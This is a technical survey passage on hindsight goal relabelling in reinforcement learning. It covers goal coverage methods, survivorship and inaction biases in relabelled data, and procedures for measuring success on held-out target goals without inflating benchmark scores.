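The OMEGA paper's most direct demonstration of the coverage problem varies only the height of the targets. It trained DDPG with HER on the lifting task with targets spread evenly over a range of heights, then repeated the training with higher ranges (three runs each). As the targets went up, the agent could no longer solve the task in a reasonable time. OMEGA, the paper's own method, coped with the increase in height. It uses the same learning algorithm and differs mainly in how it picks the commanded goals. This kind of learner could therefore reach the high targets, and the HER agent seems to have lacked experience of getting a box to those heights.

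### Three tasks on which relabelling worked

The 2017 experiments show how well relabelling can work when there is some overlap. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a simulated arm on pushing a box, sliding a puck to a place beyond the arm's reach, and pick-and-place. They checked for success at the end of each episode, with a tolerance of 7 cm (20 cm for sliding), and averaged the results over five random seeds.

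DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. The researchers also tried giving it a bonus for visiting rarely seen arrangements of box and target. The best of 44 bonus settings made some progress on sliding and none on the other two tasks. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. Success was measured on the commanded goals, which here come from the target distribution, so practice on relabelled goals greatly improved success on target goals.

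On the two table-top tasks, almost any contact with the object produces a useful achieved goal. A clumsy push leaves the box somewhere on the table, often on a spot that the program might set as the goal in another episode. The sliding targets lie in a 60 cm square, and about 35% of that area is within 20 cm of the centre, so a puck that always stopped at the centre would succeed on roughly a third of the targets. With relabelling, the agent must still learn which push leads to which place, but it doesn't have to discover a new kind of movement first.

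Pick-and-place is different because all of its targets were in the air, where pushing can't move the box. The researchers made the task learnable by starting half of the training episodes from the recorded grasp mentioned earlier. From that state, almost any upward movement of the arm lifts the box to a point in the air, and relabelling that point as the goal makes the episode a successful example. Once the agent has learned what it can do with a box in its grip, Q-learning can pass that value back to the actions that lead to a grasp.

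Their paper also says that HER, unlike an explicit curriculum, needs no control over where episodes start. That is true of the algorithm, but in this experiment they did control where episodes started, and a footnote says they could not train any policy for the task without the recorded state.

#### Training on many goals when only one matters

The paper also tests whether HER helps when the designer cares about only one goal. The researchers repeated the three tasks with the same goal in every episode. DDPG with HER did much better than DDPG alone, even though most of the relabelled goals were ones nobody wanted. HER learned faster when the training episodes had many different goals, so the researchers recommend training on many goals even if only one matters.

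"Hindsight Experience Replay" provides some of the best evidence that practice on other goals can help an agent reach a target goal. I'd put more weight on its comparison of agents trained with and without HER, because both face the same single goal. Its advice to train on many goals comes from comparing two sets of learning curves, each apparently measuring success on its own goals. Faster improvement in average success over many goals is not quite the same as faster improvement on the one goal that matters. A cleaner test would train one agent on many goals and another on just that one, then test both on that one goal.

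### How the goals of pick-and-place changed

The footnote about the recorded state also reports a later finding that training works without that state if the target is sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. Plappert and colleagues adopted this mix for the public benchmark in 2018 and dropped the recorded state. Their report doesn't give the proportions, but according to Pitis and colleagues, half of the targets are on the table and the other half are spread between 0 and 45 cm above it. They add that this easier mix was designed so that a plain HER agent could solve the task.

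Table goals probably help by changing what the arm does during an episode, since relabelling already supplies plenty of examples of them. An arm given only air goals has no successful example of how to respond to them, and may wave about nowhere near the box. When half of its commands are table goals, the arm can use what it has learned from relabelling, so it goes to the box and moves it around. Each contact is another chance of an accidental grasp, much as the cube-lifting team described.

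The new mix also changes what a score on the task means. An arm that pushes perfectly but never lifts would succeed on the 50% of targets that are on the table. With a tolerance of 5 cm, it could also succeed on air targets up to 5 cm high by leaving the box directly underneath. Those are 5/45 of the air targets, or about another 5.6% of all targets.

| Version of the task | Target heights | Best score for an arm that only pushes |
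|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017 | 10 to 45 cm | 0% |
| Plappert and colleagues, 2018 | half on the table, half from 0 to 45 cm | about 56% |
| Pitis and colleagues, 2020 | 20 to 45 cm | 0% |

So the same pusher could go from 0% to 56% on "pick and place" with no change in its policy. A score of 80% on the 2018 version is also ambiguous. If the arm is perfect at pushing, it succeeds on about 55% of the targets that require a lift. Separate figures for table and air targets would remove the ambiguity. The Farama Foundation's current version still describes the target as on top of a table or in mid-air, so new results have the same problem.

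The table goals are still useful in training because they are a simple way to get an arm to learn to lift, but they need not be part of the test. A designer who wants boxes in both places should test both.

*Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* varies the mix of targets across three settings. The simple setting keeps half of the targets on the table, the hard setting spreads all of them evenly through the original goal area, and the intermediate setting is halfway between. HER eventually reached a success rate similar to that of the paper's own method in the simple setting and, more slowly, in the intermediate one. In the hard setting, it had trouble solving the task at all.

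Scores drop from the simple to the hard setting partly because the test changes, with the easy table targets removed from evaluation as well as from training. Comparing methods within the hard setting avoids this problem, since they all face the same targets. In that setting, the paper's own method, which rewards the arm for touching the box and replays episodes with contact more often, clearly beat HER and converged within 20 to 30 rounds of 40 episodes. For pick-and-place, the contact reward or the more frequent replay alone did about as well as both together.

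That last result slightly complicates the coverage argument. Replaying contact-rich episodes more often requires no extra reward for exploring, so the agent must already have been collecting some useful experience that HER replayed too rarely. The hard setting also includes some very low targets, so the achieved goals probably overlapped with the target from early on. When the overlap is small, how the learner uses it seems to matter a good deal.

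### Steering practice towards the target

Both fixes for pick-and-place, the recorded grasp and the table goals, came from people who knew what the arm had to learn. Other methods try to find the intermediate goals automatically.

Pitis and colleagues address the case where the divergence is infinite. The agent can't then use it to judge which new goal would be an improvement, because every choice that still misses the target leaves it infinite. They therefore have the agent first spread out in all directions by maximising the entropy of its achieved goals, which measures how evenly those goals are distributed. They call this objective MEGA, for maximum entropy goal achievement.

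1. It draws 100 candidates at random from the goals achieved so far.
2. It discards candidates that the agent's value estimates rate as out of reach.
3. It estimates how densely the past achieved goals cluster around each remaining candidate, and commands the one in the sparsest area.
4. Each time the agent reaches that goal during the episode, the program makes its actions more random, so that it explores from there.

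OMEGA adds a gradual switch to the designer's goals. At the start of each episode, the program commands a target goal with probability α and a MEGA goal otherwise, where

α = 1 / max(b + KL(target || achieved), 1)

and b is a constant, which the researchers set to −3. For the invented robot above, α is 0 while no achieved goal is in the air. It is about 0.26 when one achieved goal in 10,000 is in the air, about 0.49 at one in 1,000, and already 1 at one in 100. The agent can therefore move on to the designer's goals long before it is any good at them. (The real program estimates the divergence from smooth densities instead of two categories, so its numbers would differ.)

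In the maze that no baseline solved, MEGA and OMEGA reached the target area in roughly 2,000 episodes. The best earlier method needed about 7.5 million steps to reach 90% success, which makes the new ones almost 100 times faster. In a second maze, where a simulated four-legged "ant" had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, the improvement was about tenfold over an earlier method that took 25 million steps. One baseline also solved the ant maze, by choosing goals that the agent had about an even chance of reaching. The researchers think this worked because the corridor leaves only one way to go, so harder goals are also nearer the target.

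The block-stacking task shows why the switch to target goals is needed. The robot must move two blocks and leave one on top of the other. MEGA and OMEGA both learned to do this without demonstrations, but after about 5 million steps the MEGA agent began to perform worse because it had started to pursue goals off the edge of the table, which has no walls. MEGA selects goals that are rare and hard to reach, and these were both, but they had nothing to do with stacking. OMEGA had shifted to the designer's goals by then, and its performance stayed stable.

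These comparisons somewhat favour the new methods, since the researchers tuned the settings for a MEGA agent on the first maze and then used them for all the agents. I doubt this explains the results, because the baselines failed in the way the coverage argument predicts. The baselines also shared a relabelling scheme that trains on target goals as well as achieved ones. In the mazes, about 30% of the training data had a target goal drawn from past commands. HER still failed with this scheme, as one would expect if the stored transitions never reached those goals, because target labels do little for an agent that has never been near the target.

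Hindsight Goal Generation, which Ren, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019), heads for the target from the beginning. It looks through past achieved goals for ones that lie close to target goals and that the agent's value estimates rate as reachable, then commands those. Roughly, it chooses a practice distribution T that maximises

V(T) − L · D(T, target),

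where V(T) is the expected return on the practice goals, D is the Wasserstein distance and L sets how much distance counts. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one would have to move the practice goals to turn them into the target goals. It stays finite when the two don't overlap, so it can prefer a box 10 cm up to a box on the table even if every target is at 30 cm. On several simulated robot tasks, the method learned from fewer episodes than HER.

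This approach requires someone to supply a sensible distance. Height works for lifting, where a higher position is closer to the target. In a maze, the achieved goal nearest to the target in a straight line may be on the wrong side of a wall, and a method that relied on straight-line distance could keep sending the agent there. Pitis and colleagues give this as their reason for expanding in all directions, which takes longer in an open space but can't get stuck behind a wall in the same way.

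### Long-horizon goals in 2026

Matthews and colleagues recently tested agents on a much more varied set of goals. The 512 goals in their version of Craftax range from standing next to a tree to standing next to the final boss. They apply a simple coverage filter to every method, so the program commands only goals that the agent has observed at least once. Most episodes still miss the commanded goal, so evidently an agent that has reached a goal once often can't reach it on request.

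On this full version, two standard agents that learned only from their commanded goals did quite poorly. Adding HER to one of them, a Q-learning agent, helped only marginally. The all-goals network did far better, and pairing it with a standard network did best. Perhaps HER helps so little because it relabels with goals that the episode achieved, which in a survival game are mostly common events such as standing next to a tree, while an update on all goals always includes the rare ones.

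All-goals learning used to require too much computation. Relabelling every transition 512 times made training 264 times slower than the researchers' method. Their method has the network output values for all goals at once and runs only 34% slower than learning about a single goal, but it needs a finite list of goals, so it doesn't suit every task.

Without the coverage filter, the all-goals methods led by even more. This fits the coverage argument, because an agent that learns only from its commanded goal learns almost nothing from an episode spent on an impossible goal, while an all-goals agent can still learn from whatever happened during the episode.

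The advantage is smaller where the agent can reach most goals. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, a standard agent that learned only from commanded goals did relatively well, and the Q-learning agent with HER beat the basic all-goals network. The researchers also tested two ant mazes, replacing the continuous space of positions with a grid of goals. The all-goals method did best on the smaller maze and about as well as HER and a third method on the larger one. The researchers suggest that the main difficulty in these mazes may be learning to walk, whatever the destination.

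## How relabelled data can misstate what a policy can do

An agent that reaches its target goals can still learn something false from relabelled data. Because the program picks each new goal after seeing how the attempt turned out, the data as a whole can mislead even if every label is accurate. Accuracy is also not guaranteed when a language model writes the labels.

### Luck counted as skill

Suppose a robot makes a single choice between actions A and B, and the designer always commands the same goal, g. In 100 tries each, A reaches g 10 times and B reaches it 80 times. Under the "final" strategy, the program stores a second copy of each try, labelled with wherever the robot ended up. The copies labelled g are A's 10 successes and B's 80, so in those copies both actions appear to work 100% of the time. The copies of A's 90 failures are stored under other goals, where they count as successes.

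The learner also trains on the original data, which lowers the estimates. For A, the data labelled g contain 100 original tries, 10 of them successful, plus 10 successful copies, so the estimated success rate is 20/110, or 18%. For B, it is 160/180, or 89%. Both estimates are still higher than the true rates of 10% and 80%.

More generally, if an action reaches g with probability p and the program stores k relabelled copies of each try, the apparent success rate is

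(1 + k)p / (1 + kp).

| Relabelled copies per try (k) | Apparent success of A | Apparent success of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 18% | 89% |
| 4 | 36% | 95% |
| 8 | 50% | 97% |
| relabelled copies only | 100% | 100% |

At k = 8, one of the settings that worked best for HER, an action that fails nine times out of ten appears to succeed half the time.

As long as the data include some originals, the learner still ranks B above A. The exaggeration does more harm when the learner must choose between a risky shortcut and a slow, safe route. Suppose the safe route always works but takes five extra steps, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.825. The safe route is worth 0.825⁵ ≈ 0.38. A shortcut that works a quarter of the time is worth 0.25, but with k = 8 it appears to work 75% of the time, so the learner takes it.

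*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment much like this one on a small grid, with the same discount and the same k. The short route passed a spot with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. Ordinary Q-learning learned to take the long way round, while HER took the short route and succeeded less often. *USHER* calls the problem survivorship bias and describes the resulting behaviour as a tendency to "run red lights".

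### Why the goal carries information about luck

The goal has no effect on how the environment responds, which is the usual defence of relabelling. But a goal chosen from later states reveals how the chance events turned out. If the program relabelled a try of A with g, the try must have worked.

Schramm and colleagues derive the size of the distortion. Leaving out the terms for the commanded goal and the time remaining, their formula is

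f(s′ | s, a, g) = f(s′ | s, a) · f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a).

The left side is the probability that the next state s′ follows action a in the data relabelled with g. The first factor on the right is the true probability that it follows. In the fraction, f(g | s′) is the probability that the program will pick g as the new goal once the agent is in s′, and f(g | s, a) is the same probability given only the current state s and the action a. For action A and a next state that satisfies g, the fraction is 1/0.1, so the relabelled data overstate the probability of that outcome tenfold. The researchers believe that an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, is wrong because its proof assumes that the goal and the next state are independent, which amounts to setting this fraction to 1.

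In a deterministic environment the fraction is 1, because each action has only one possible next state and learning the goal can't change that state's probability. The formula for apparent success is consistent with this, since it leaves p = 0 and p = 1 unchanged. Schramm and colleagues credit Blier and Ollivier with showing that HER is unbiased in this case. However, a deterministic environment can appear random if the policy's observations leave out something relevant, such as whether a door around the corner is locked, and the bias can then return.

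A second, weaker way to avoid this error applies when goals are points in continuous space. A relabelled goal then almost never coincides exactly with the commanded one, so the data for that exact point are all originals. Schramm and colleagues prove that the learner's target value is then correct at the commanded goal. But a neural network gives similar answers for neighbouring points, so relabelled copies of lucky attempts that ended a centimetre away can still raise its estimate for the commanded goal. They warn that removing this error might take an unacceptably large amount of data.

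Relabelled data can cause bias even in a deterministic environment. Some methods speed up learning by adding up the rewards from several recorded steps before using the value estimate. The agent took those steps while pursuing another goal, so they may be better or worse than the steps the current policy would take. Wu and Chen (2023) study this separate "off-policy bias" in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, using deterministic environments to keep hindsight bias out of their results.

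### Correcting for luck

Schramm and colleagues' correction gives less weight to outcomes that relabelling overstates. Weights alone can't correct the relabelled copies of A, because the copies labelled g include no failures that could be given more weight. The method therefore mixes in goals drawn at random from the whole goal space, regardless of the outcome.

In the one-step example, suppose A has 100 relabelled copies for g, all successes, and 100 transitions that the program paired with g regardless of the outcome, 10 of them successes. A appears to succeed in 110 of 200 cases, or 55%. The correction weights each success by about 0.18 and each failure by 2. The weighted totals are then 20 for success and 180 for failure, which gives the true rate of 10%.

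In a real task nobody knows the probabilities behind these weights, so the agent's network has to learn them as well. Large weights also make training noisy. The researchers got the best performance by limiting the weights to between roughly 0.77 and 1.3, which leaves some of the bias in place. The method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

They compared the two methods on several tasks with some element of chance.

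| Task | What can go wrong | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball (simulated) | wind, with 50% probability | 55% | 75% |
| Driving to a goal (simulated) | the faster route is unreliable | about 50% | near 100% |
| Driving to a goal (physical robot) | the faster route is unreliable | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When something blocked the short route, the HER robot kept driving into the obstacle, while the USHER robot hit it once and went around. This physical trial is weak evidence by itself because the methods differed by only two successes. In a simulated driving task with a traffic light, the HER agent ran the red light and the USHER agent waited. The two methods performed about equally well on three standard arm tasks that involve no chance (reaching, pushing and sliding), as the theory predicts.

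The most extreme result comes from an environment with a "freeze" action, which sends the agent to a random place and holds it there for the rest of the episode. Plappert and colleagues imagined nearly the same case in 2018. HER learned to freeze every time and failed, while USHER learned a successful policy.

Label success would not reveal any of this, because the agent that always freezes scores 100% on its relabelled copies. Relabelled-goal success and target success would both reveal it, because the agent has to reach a goal fixed before the dice are rolled. Self-set success would too, unless the goal generator responded to the failures by choosing easier goals. None of these rates can show that luck is the cause. To detect that, Schramm and colleagues also compare the return an agent predicts at the start of an episode with the return it gets. HER's predictions on the grid were too high.

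### A different account of the bias

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, attribute hindsight bias to the policy rather than the environment. Relabelling pairs the old action with a new goal, but the policy would probably have acted differently if it had been given that goal. They argue that the relabelled data therefore overstate how likely the policy is to take that action. To correct this, they make rewards larger on relabelled data than on original data, which pushes the policy towards the recorded actions. With rewards of −1 and 0, each relabelled step that misses the goal receives a smaller penalty.

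The method needed less experience than HER on two simulated tasks, one in which an arm reaches for a target and one in which a finger flicks a spinner to a chosen angle. That is evidence that it learns faster, but not that its value estimates are more accurate. Q-learning estimates the value of taking action a, whether or not the policy would choose it. Where luck matters, larger hindsight rewards should make these estimates less accurate. In the one-step example, if successes earn 1 and the program doubles the reward on relabelled copies, A's average rises from 0.18 to 0.27 (30/110), further from the true value of 0.10.

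### Inaction counted as success

Relabelling can mislead even when the outcome doesn't depend on luck. If a robot arm never touches the box, relabelling turns its attempt into a successful demonstration of leaving the box where it is.

The damage depends on how the learner uses the demonstration. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) copies it. For each stored state s, action a and relabelled goal g, GCSL minimises −log π(a | s, g), which makes the policy more likely to choose a in state s when given goal g. Suppose an untrained arm moves the object in only 5% of episodes. Then 95% of the first examples show the object staying put. A policy that copies them will rarely move the object either, so the next batch of examples, which that policy collects, will also mostly show the object staying put.

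*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* tests this with its achieved-goal change ratio (how often the object ends up somewhere new). It plots GCSL's final success on each task against the ratio for a random policy. The limit on copying appears as a rising line that the success rates seem to stay below. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the paper presents copying inactive episodes only as a suspected cause.

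HER probably got above this line because it is trained to reach goals in fewer steps. If an arm waves about for 30 steps and then pushes the box, GCSL copies the waving as faithfully as the push. HER's learner gets a reward of −1 for every step before the box reaches the goal, so it takes a quicker route if its value estimates contain one.

The paper's own method, hindsight divergence minimization (HDM), adds to HER by copying some actions. HDM reads the agent's value estimates as the estimated number of steps left to the goal, and copies an action only if it reduced that estimate by more than a set amount. The table gives success rates in tests after training, averaged over five random seeds.

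| Task | GCSL (copying only) | HER | HER plus copying everything | HDM (HER plus selective copying) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through four rooms | 78% | 86% | 83% | 96% |
| Landing a spacecraft at a chosen spot | 50% | 51% | 35% | 58% |
| Pushing a puck | 45% | 55% | 53% | 66% |
| Opening a door to a chosen angle | 19% | 84% | 76% | 89% |
| Turning a valve with a claw | 17% | 20% | 17% | 28% |

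Copying everything lowered HER's average on all five tasks, although some of the drops are within the margin of error, while selective copying raised it on all five. The relabelled episodes therefore contain actions worth imitating, but the learner needs a way to tell them from the rest.

A high change ratio doesn't guarantee learning. In a task where a simulated hand rotates a block, the ratio was 1 even for random movements. HER with rewards of −1 and 0 learned the task, but two variants with rewards of 0 and 1 learned nothing. Knocking a box off the table also counts fully toward the ratio. The ratio works best as an early warning, because a value near zero means that in most relabelled successes the agent left the object alone. On several arm tasks, the ratio often rose before success did.

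Label success is useless here because the idle arm scores 100%. Relabelled-goal success helps only if the starting positions vary. If every episode starts with the box on the same spot, the pool contains one goal, and an idle arm reaches it in every fresh episode. Self-set success has the same weakness when the agent picks its goals from those it has already achieved. Target success exposes the idle arm, as long as the designer discards targets already satisfied at the start.

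### How much relabelled data to use

The proportion of relabelled data matters even without luck or idle episodes. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared their four replay strategies at different values of k, using both the best and the average test-episode performance over training.

The "final", "episode" and "future" strategies all solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly at every k, but only "future" came close to perfect on sliding. The "random" strategy was unreliable even on the two easier tasks. Most of its relabelled copies contain no success, because the current episode rarely reaches the goals that "random" draws. The researchers concluded that the most valuable goals are those the agent is about to reach.

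The researchers attribute the drop in performance above k = 8 to a shortage of data with original goals. In a batch of 128, an average of about 26 examples have their original goal at k = 4, 14 at k = 8 and 8 at k = 16. The explanation is plausible, since only the original copies are certain to concern goals the designer chose. Adding relabelled goals while fixing the number of originals in each batch would test it more directly.

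Under the "future" strategy, label success keeps rising as k increases, even when test performance falls. The tests used the designer's goals, so target success revealed the decline. Relabelled-goal success might well not show this decline, because a larger k gives the agent more practice on relabelled goals.

The "random" strategy introduces hardly any survivorship bias, an advantage that these tasks could not show. Its goals are almost independent of how the current attempt turned out. The "future" strategy supplies many successes but selects them by outcome. USHER in effect combines the two, using hindsight goals for the successes and random goals for the failures that hindsight leaves out.

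### When one state satisfies many goals

Most relabelling methods, including the one Lei and colleagues proposed in 2025, assume that each state corresponds to exactly one goal, as a box has exactly one position. Lei and colleagues' method also borrows actions that the policy would take towards other goals, which assumes that all states satisfying a goal can reach one another and are about equally well placed to reach other goals. This is reasonable for a robot standing at a given spot, which can turn around if it faces the wrong way. It fails in a game like Craftax, where "next to a tree" describes both a player with a diamond pickaxe and a player with nothing. Their analysis also treats a goal as permanently achieved once reached, but Wu and Chen stress that an agent may reach a goal by accident and be unable to stay there, as when an object slides across its target without stopping.

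In the Craftax experiments by Matthews and colleagues, a state can satisfy many goals at once, so the relabelled data can depend heavily on which goal the program credits. Suppose a player gathers five pieces of wood while standing next to a tree, in a state that satisfies 20 goals. Label success is 100% whichever goal the program picks. If it picks one at random, it records the wood as an achievement only one time in 20. If it picks "next to a tree", which may have been true from the start, the episode becomes another case of inaction counted as success.

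Matthews and colleagues tried several versions of HER, and the best produced a marginal gain on the full game. Their all-goals update doesn't require choosing a goal. It should also prevent survivorship bias, since the outcome no longer determines which goals the learner trains on.

With the all-goals update, the network's value estimates often grew without limit until the researchers forced them into the range from 0 to 1, where all returns in these experiments lie. An estimate above 1 is obviously wrong, but an estimate of 0.9 looks reasonable even if the agent seldom reaches the goal. Exposing that error requires new attempts at the goal. Researchers must also report the result separately, because in an average over 512 equally weighted goals, complete failure on one changes target success by only 0.2 percentage points.

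## Holding out target goals and reporting them separately

New attempts at the designer's goals would reveal the idle arm, the lucky shortcut and the inflated value estimate. But published papers use "test success" in several senses, some of which allow the test goals into the training data. A designer who wants a reliable figure therefore has to make a few decisions before training starts.

### A procedure for measuring target success

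1. Fix the test. The designer writes down the target goals, how much each one counts in the average, the starting states and the success test. The success test needs a tolerance and a rule about timing, such as whether a single touch is enough.
2. Run fresh episodes. At each checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the policy, the program commands target goals and records whether the agent reaches them. It switches off exploration noise, relabels nothing, and keeps these episodes out of the replay buffer.
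3. Report target success on its own. Training measures can go beside it but never into the same average.

Pooling training and target episodes gives a misleading success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 850 of 1,000 training episodes (85%) and 20 of 200 target episodes (10%). The pooled rate is 72.5%, which describes neither set, and running more training episodes would raise it even if the agent had not improved.

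*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good model for specifying a fixed test. It lists the goal coordinates, success radius and training budget for each of its nine tasks. Similar-looking tasks can measure different things. In AntPush, where a four-legged robot has to push a box out of its way, success depends on the robot's position, but in AntSoccer it depends on the ball's.

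The test should also use the designer's version of each goal, even if the agent uses a different version. Matthews and colleagues tested their all-goals method on the exact positions in the ant mazes, so any error from rounding those positions to a grid counted against the method.

Exploration noise can make a policy look worse than it is, so success may jump when the noise stops, even though the policy is the same. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, uses the policy's average action in most tests, except in a drawing task where a little randomness keeps the agent from getting stuck. Either choice is fine if the designer makes it beforehand and reports it.

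The target goals must also be hard enough. Plappert and colleagues warn that a high score on their easiest task, moving the gripper to a point, means little because even partly broken programs sometimes learn it. For each type of task, Park and colleagues aimed for at least one version on which the best existing method succeeds 20–30% of the time. That leaves room for improvement and shows that the task is solvable.

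A test can include conditions where learning from past outcomes tends to mislead. One OGBench maze has black holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. QRL, a method that estimates the shortest path between any two states, succeeded 86% of the time in an ordinary maze of the same size and 4% of the time in this one. Park and colleagues describe such methods as optimistically biased when outcomes depend on chance.

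### Three meanings of "test"

The weakest arrangement, which could be called separate scoring, separates only the training episodes from the scoring episodes. The program commands the target goals in training and relabels freely, then measures success on goals of the same kind in new episodes. Plappert and colleagues tested this way, as did Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, which introduced the JaxGCRL benchmark.

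In JaxGCRL's Pusher task, an arm has to push a puck to a target. Scoring success on target goals separately from success on relabelled goals is enough to reveal an arm that doesn't move the puck. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute the poor test results of one of their HER agents to relabelled episodes in which the puck never moved.

In an uncommanded test, the program never commands the test goals during training, but it may still relabel an episode with a test goal that the agent happened to reach. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) sets up its problem this way, giving the learner no access to the distribution of test goals and requiring it to learn to reach any goal in its dataset. The holdout tasks for Alice and Bob, two robot agents, also belong here, since Alice sets Bob's goals and might set something similar to a holdout task by chance.

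A barred test goes further and keeps the test goals out of relabelling too.

| Type of test | Can training command the goal? | Can relabelling use it? | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | yes | yes | The agent reaches its training goals on request |
| Uncommanded | no | yes | The agent reaches goals that nobody requested in training, perhaps after practising them under relabelling |
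| Barred | no | no | The agent generalises to goals it never trained on |

A less strict test is sometimes enough. If a factory robot will only ever put boxes in the same 20 places, scoring it separately on those places measures what the factory wants. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) even shows the agent its target, one of a fixed list of over 50 block structures, and gives it many episodes to work out how to build that structure. Success on this test supports the claim that an agent can learn by experiment. In the paper's experiments, neither language-model agents nor reinforcement learning from scratch solved any of the non-trivial structures.

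### How relabelling carries held-out goals into training

Suppose the designer reserves the back left corner of the table for testing and never commands the arm to put a box there during training. If the arm knocks a box into that corner during training, the "final" strategy stores the episode as a success at putting it there. The corner has then become a training goal, although it never appears in the log of commands.

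In OGBench, too, any state in the dataset can become a training goal. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard recipe for choosing these goals as a mixture that includes the current state and other states from the same trajectory. A noisy expert collected the standard maze data by walking to randomly chosen places, and some of those trajectories probably pass very close to the five test positions. If so, a maze score is an uncommanded test. The largest button puzzle has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible configurations, so the exact test configuration may well be missing from the data.

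OGBench also has a single-task version, which picks one of the test goals and relabels the whole dataset with the reward for that goal. The goal is the same in both versions, but the single-task version only scores it separately and doesn't hold it out, because the agent trains on the reward for that goal.

To bar a goal h, the program has to check every goal it is about to attach to a transition. A state within the tolerance ε of h already satisfies h. A goal slightly further away can still share successful states with h, and the overlap disappears only when the two goals are more than 2ε apart. A safe rule is therefore to

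discard g if |g − h| ≤ 2ε.

With a tolerance ε of 5 cm, a margin of 2ε removes a circle of radius 10 cm around each held-out point. Each circle covers 314 cm², or about 35% of a 30 cm square, so a handful of scattered test points would leave almost nothing to train on. Holding out one region, such as a corner, with the same margin around it is more practical.

The program should discard the label and draw another goal, but keep the transition. Suppose half of the pushes from some spot end in the barred corner. If the program deleted those transitions, the push would always send the box somewhere else in the remaining data, which is another form of the survivorship bias described in the previous section. Keeping them gives the agent experience of the corner as a place, so the test supports a claim about new goals in familiar surroundings.

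Held-out target goals can also enter training by routes other than relabelling after an episode. Some methods train on goals drawn at random from the whole dataset. Contrastive methods, which learn to tell the real future of a trajectory from unrelated states, use states from other trajectories in the batch as negative examples. A filter on HER's relabelling step alone would not remove target goals that enter by either route.

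A test on held-out goals would hardly work for the all-goals network of Matthews and colleagues. The network has a separate output for each goal, and an output that was never trained is unlikely to produce sensible actions. A network that takes the goal as an input could at least generalise to goals left out of training.

Distance doesn't work as a filter when goals are instructions. "Put the tape in the bowl" and "place the roll inside the dish" may mean the same thing, but a program that compares the wording would exclude one and keep the other. Systems such as AgentHER, which relabels the failed runs of language-model agents, have to handle this problem.

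### Splitting by template

A common remedy is to hold out whole kinds of task. Suppose a lab builds 200 tasks from 10 templates, such as "put the [colour] block on the [place] shelf", with 20 versions of each. If the lab holds out 40 tasks at random, the training set will still contain about 15 other versions of each one, and a good score shows that the agent can handle new combinations of colours and places. Holding out two complete templates also gives 40 test tasks, but these test the agent on kinds of request it has never trained on.

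In navigation, the maze layout corresponds to the template. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) adds randomly generated layouts to OGBench and tests each method on five new ones. On medium-sized mazes, QRL succeeded 91% of the time, while HIQL, which picks a nearby subgoal and then heads for it, never succeeded. On OGBench's own medium maze, with the same type of training data, QRL had scored 82% and HIQL 79%. The set-ups differ, since the newer paper adds planning at test time, but HIQL's failure suggests that success at reaching new goals in a familiar maze does little to predict success in unfamiliar mazes.

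Goals and surroundings can vary independently. Craftax generates a new world for every episode, so the agents that Matthews and colleagues tested pursued goals they had trained on in worlds they had never seen.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A lab that tests ten checkpoints on the target goals and publishes the best result will overstate the agent's success rate. Suppose every checkpoint has a true success rate of 30% and the lab tests each on 200 tasks. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 35% on average by chance.

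The usual solution is a validation set, a second group of goals that the lab uses to make decisions. The lab picks the checkpoint with the highest validation score, then runs that checkpoint once on the target goals. It should also use the validation goals to choose settings such as the learning rate. For the single-task version of OGBench, Park and colleagues suggest tuning on one of the five goals and holding out the other four. If the target goals come from templates not used in training, the validation goals should too, or the lab will choose the checkpoint that does best on familiar kinds of task.

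A lab can also decide in advance which checkpoints count towards the score, so that it has no choice to make after seeing the results. OGBench averages the last three checkpoints. Park and colleagues note that an earlier study took the maximum over checkpoints. That study reported 52% and 53% for QRL on two older ant-maze datasets, while Park and colleagues measured 37% and 38%. Differences between the two programs may explain part of the gap. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* sometimes averages success over all scheduled tests, which also avoids the choice but penalises an agent that starts slowly and finishes well.

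### How current benchmarks fix their test goals

Each OGBench task has five fixed pairs of a starting state and a goal, and the program shifts both slightly at random in each episode. It runs 50 episodes per goal at each checkpoint, for a total of 250 per checkpoint and 750 over the last three. Park and colleagues repeated this for eight training runs with different random seeds, or four when the agent learned from images. The episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so the agent doesn't have to stay there to succeed.

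Researchers still use this procedure. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows it exactly, with the same 750 episodes per run. *Planning as Descent* (2025) uses only 20 episodes per goal, or 100 per trained model, so two papers can report "OGBench success" from very different amounts of testing.

JaxGCRL draws its test goals from the training distribution in every environment except Humanoid, where the agent trains on goals between 1 and 5 metres away but is tested only at 5 metres. Average success in training would therefore include shorter walks that the test leaves out. An episode succeeds if the agent reaches the goal at least once, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues also report how long it stays near the goal. Even with larger networks and more data, their best agent spent less than half of the episode at the goal on seven tasks.

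Plappert and colleagues tested the agent after every 1,900 training episodes. Each test had 190 episodes without noise, 10 from each of 19 parallel workers. They did this for five training runs and plotted the median and interquartile range, so one unusual run could not move the curve much.

| Benchmark | Test goals | Relation to training goals | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
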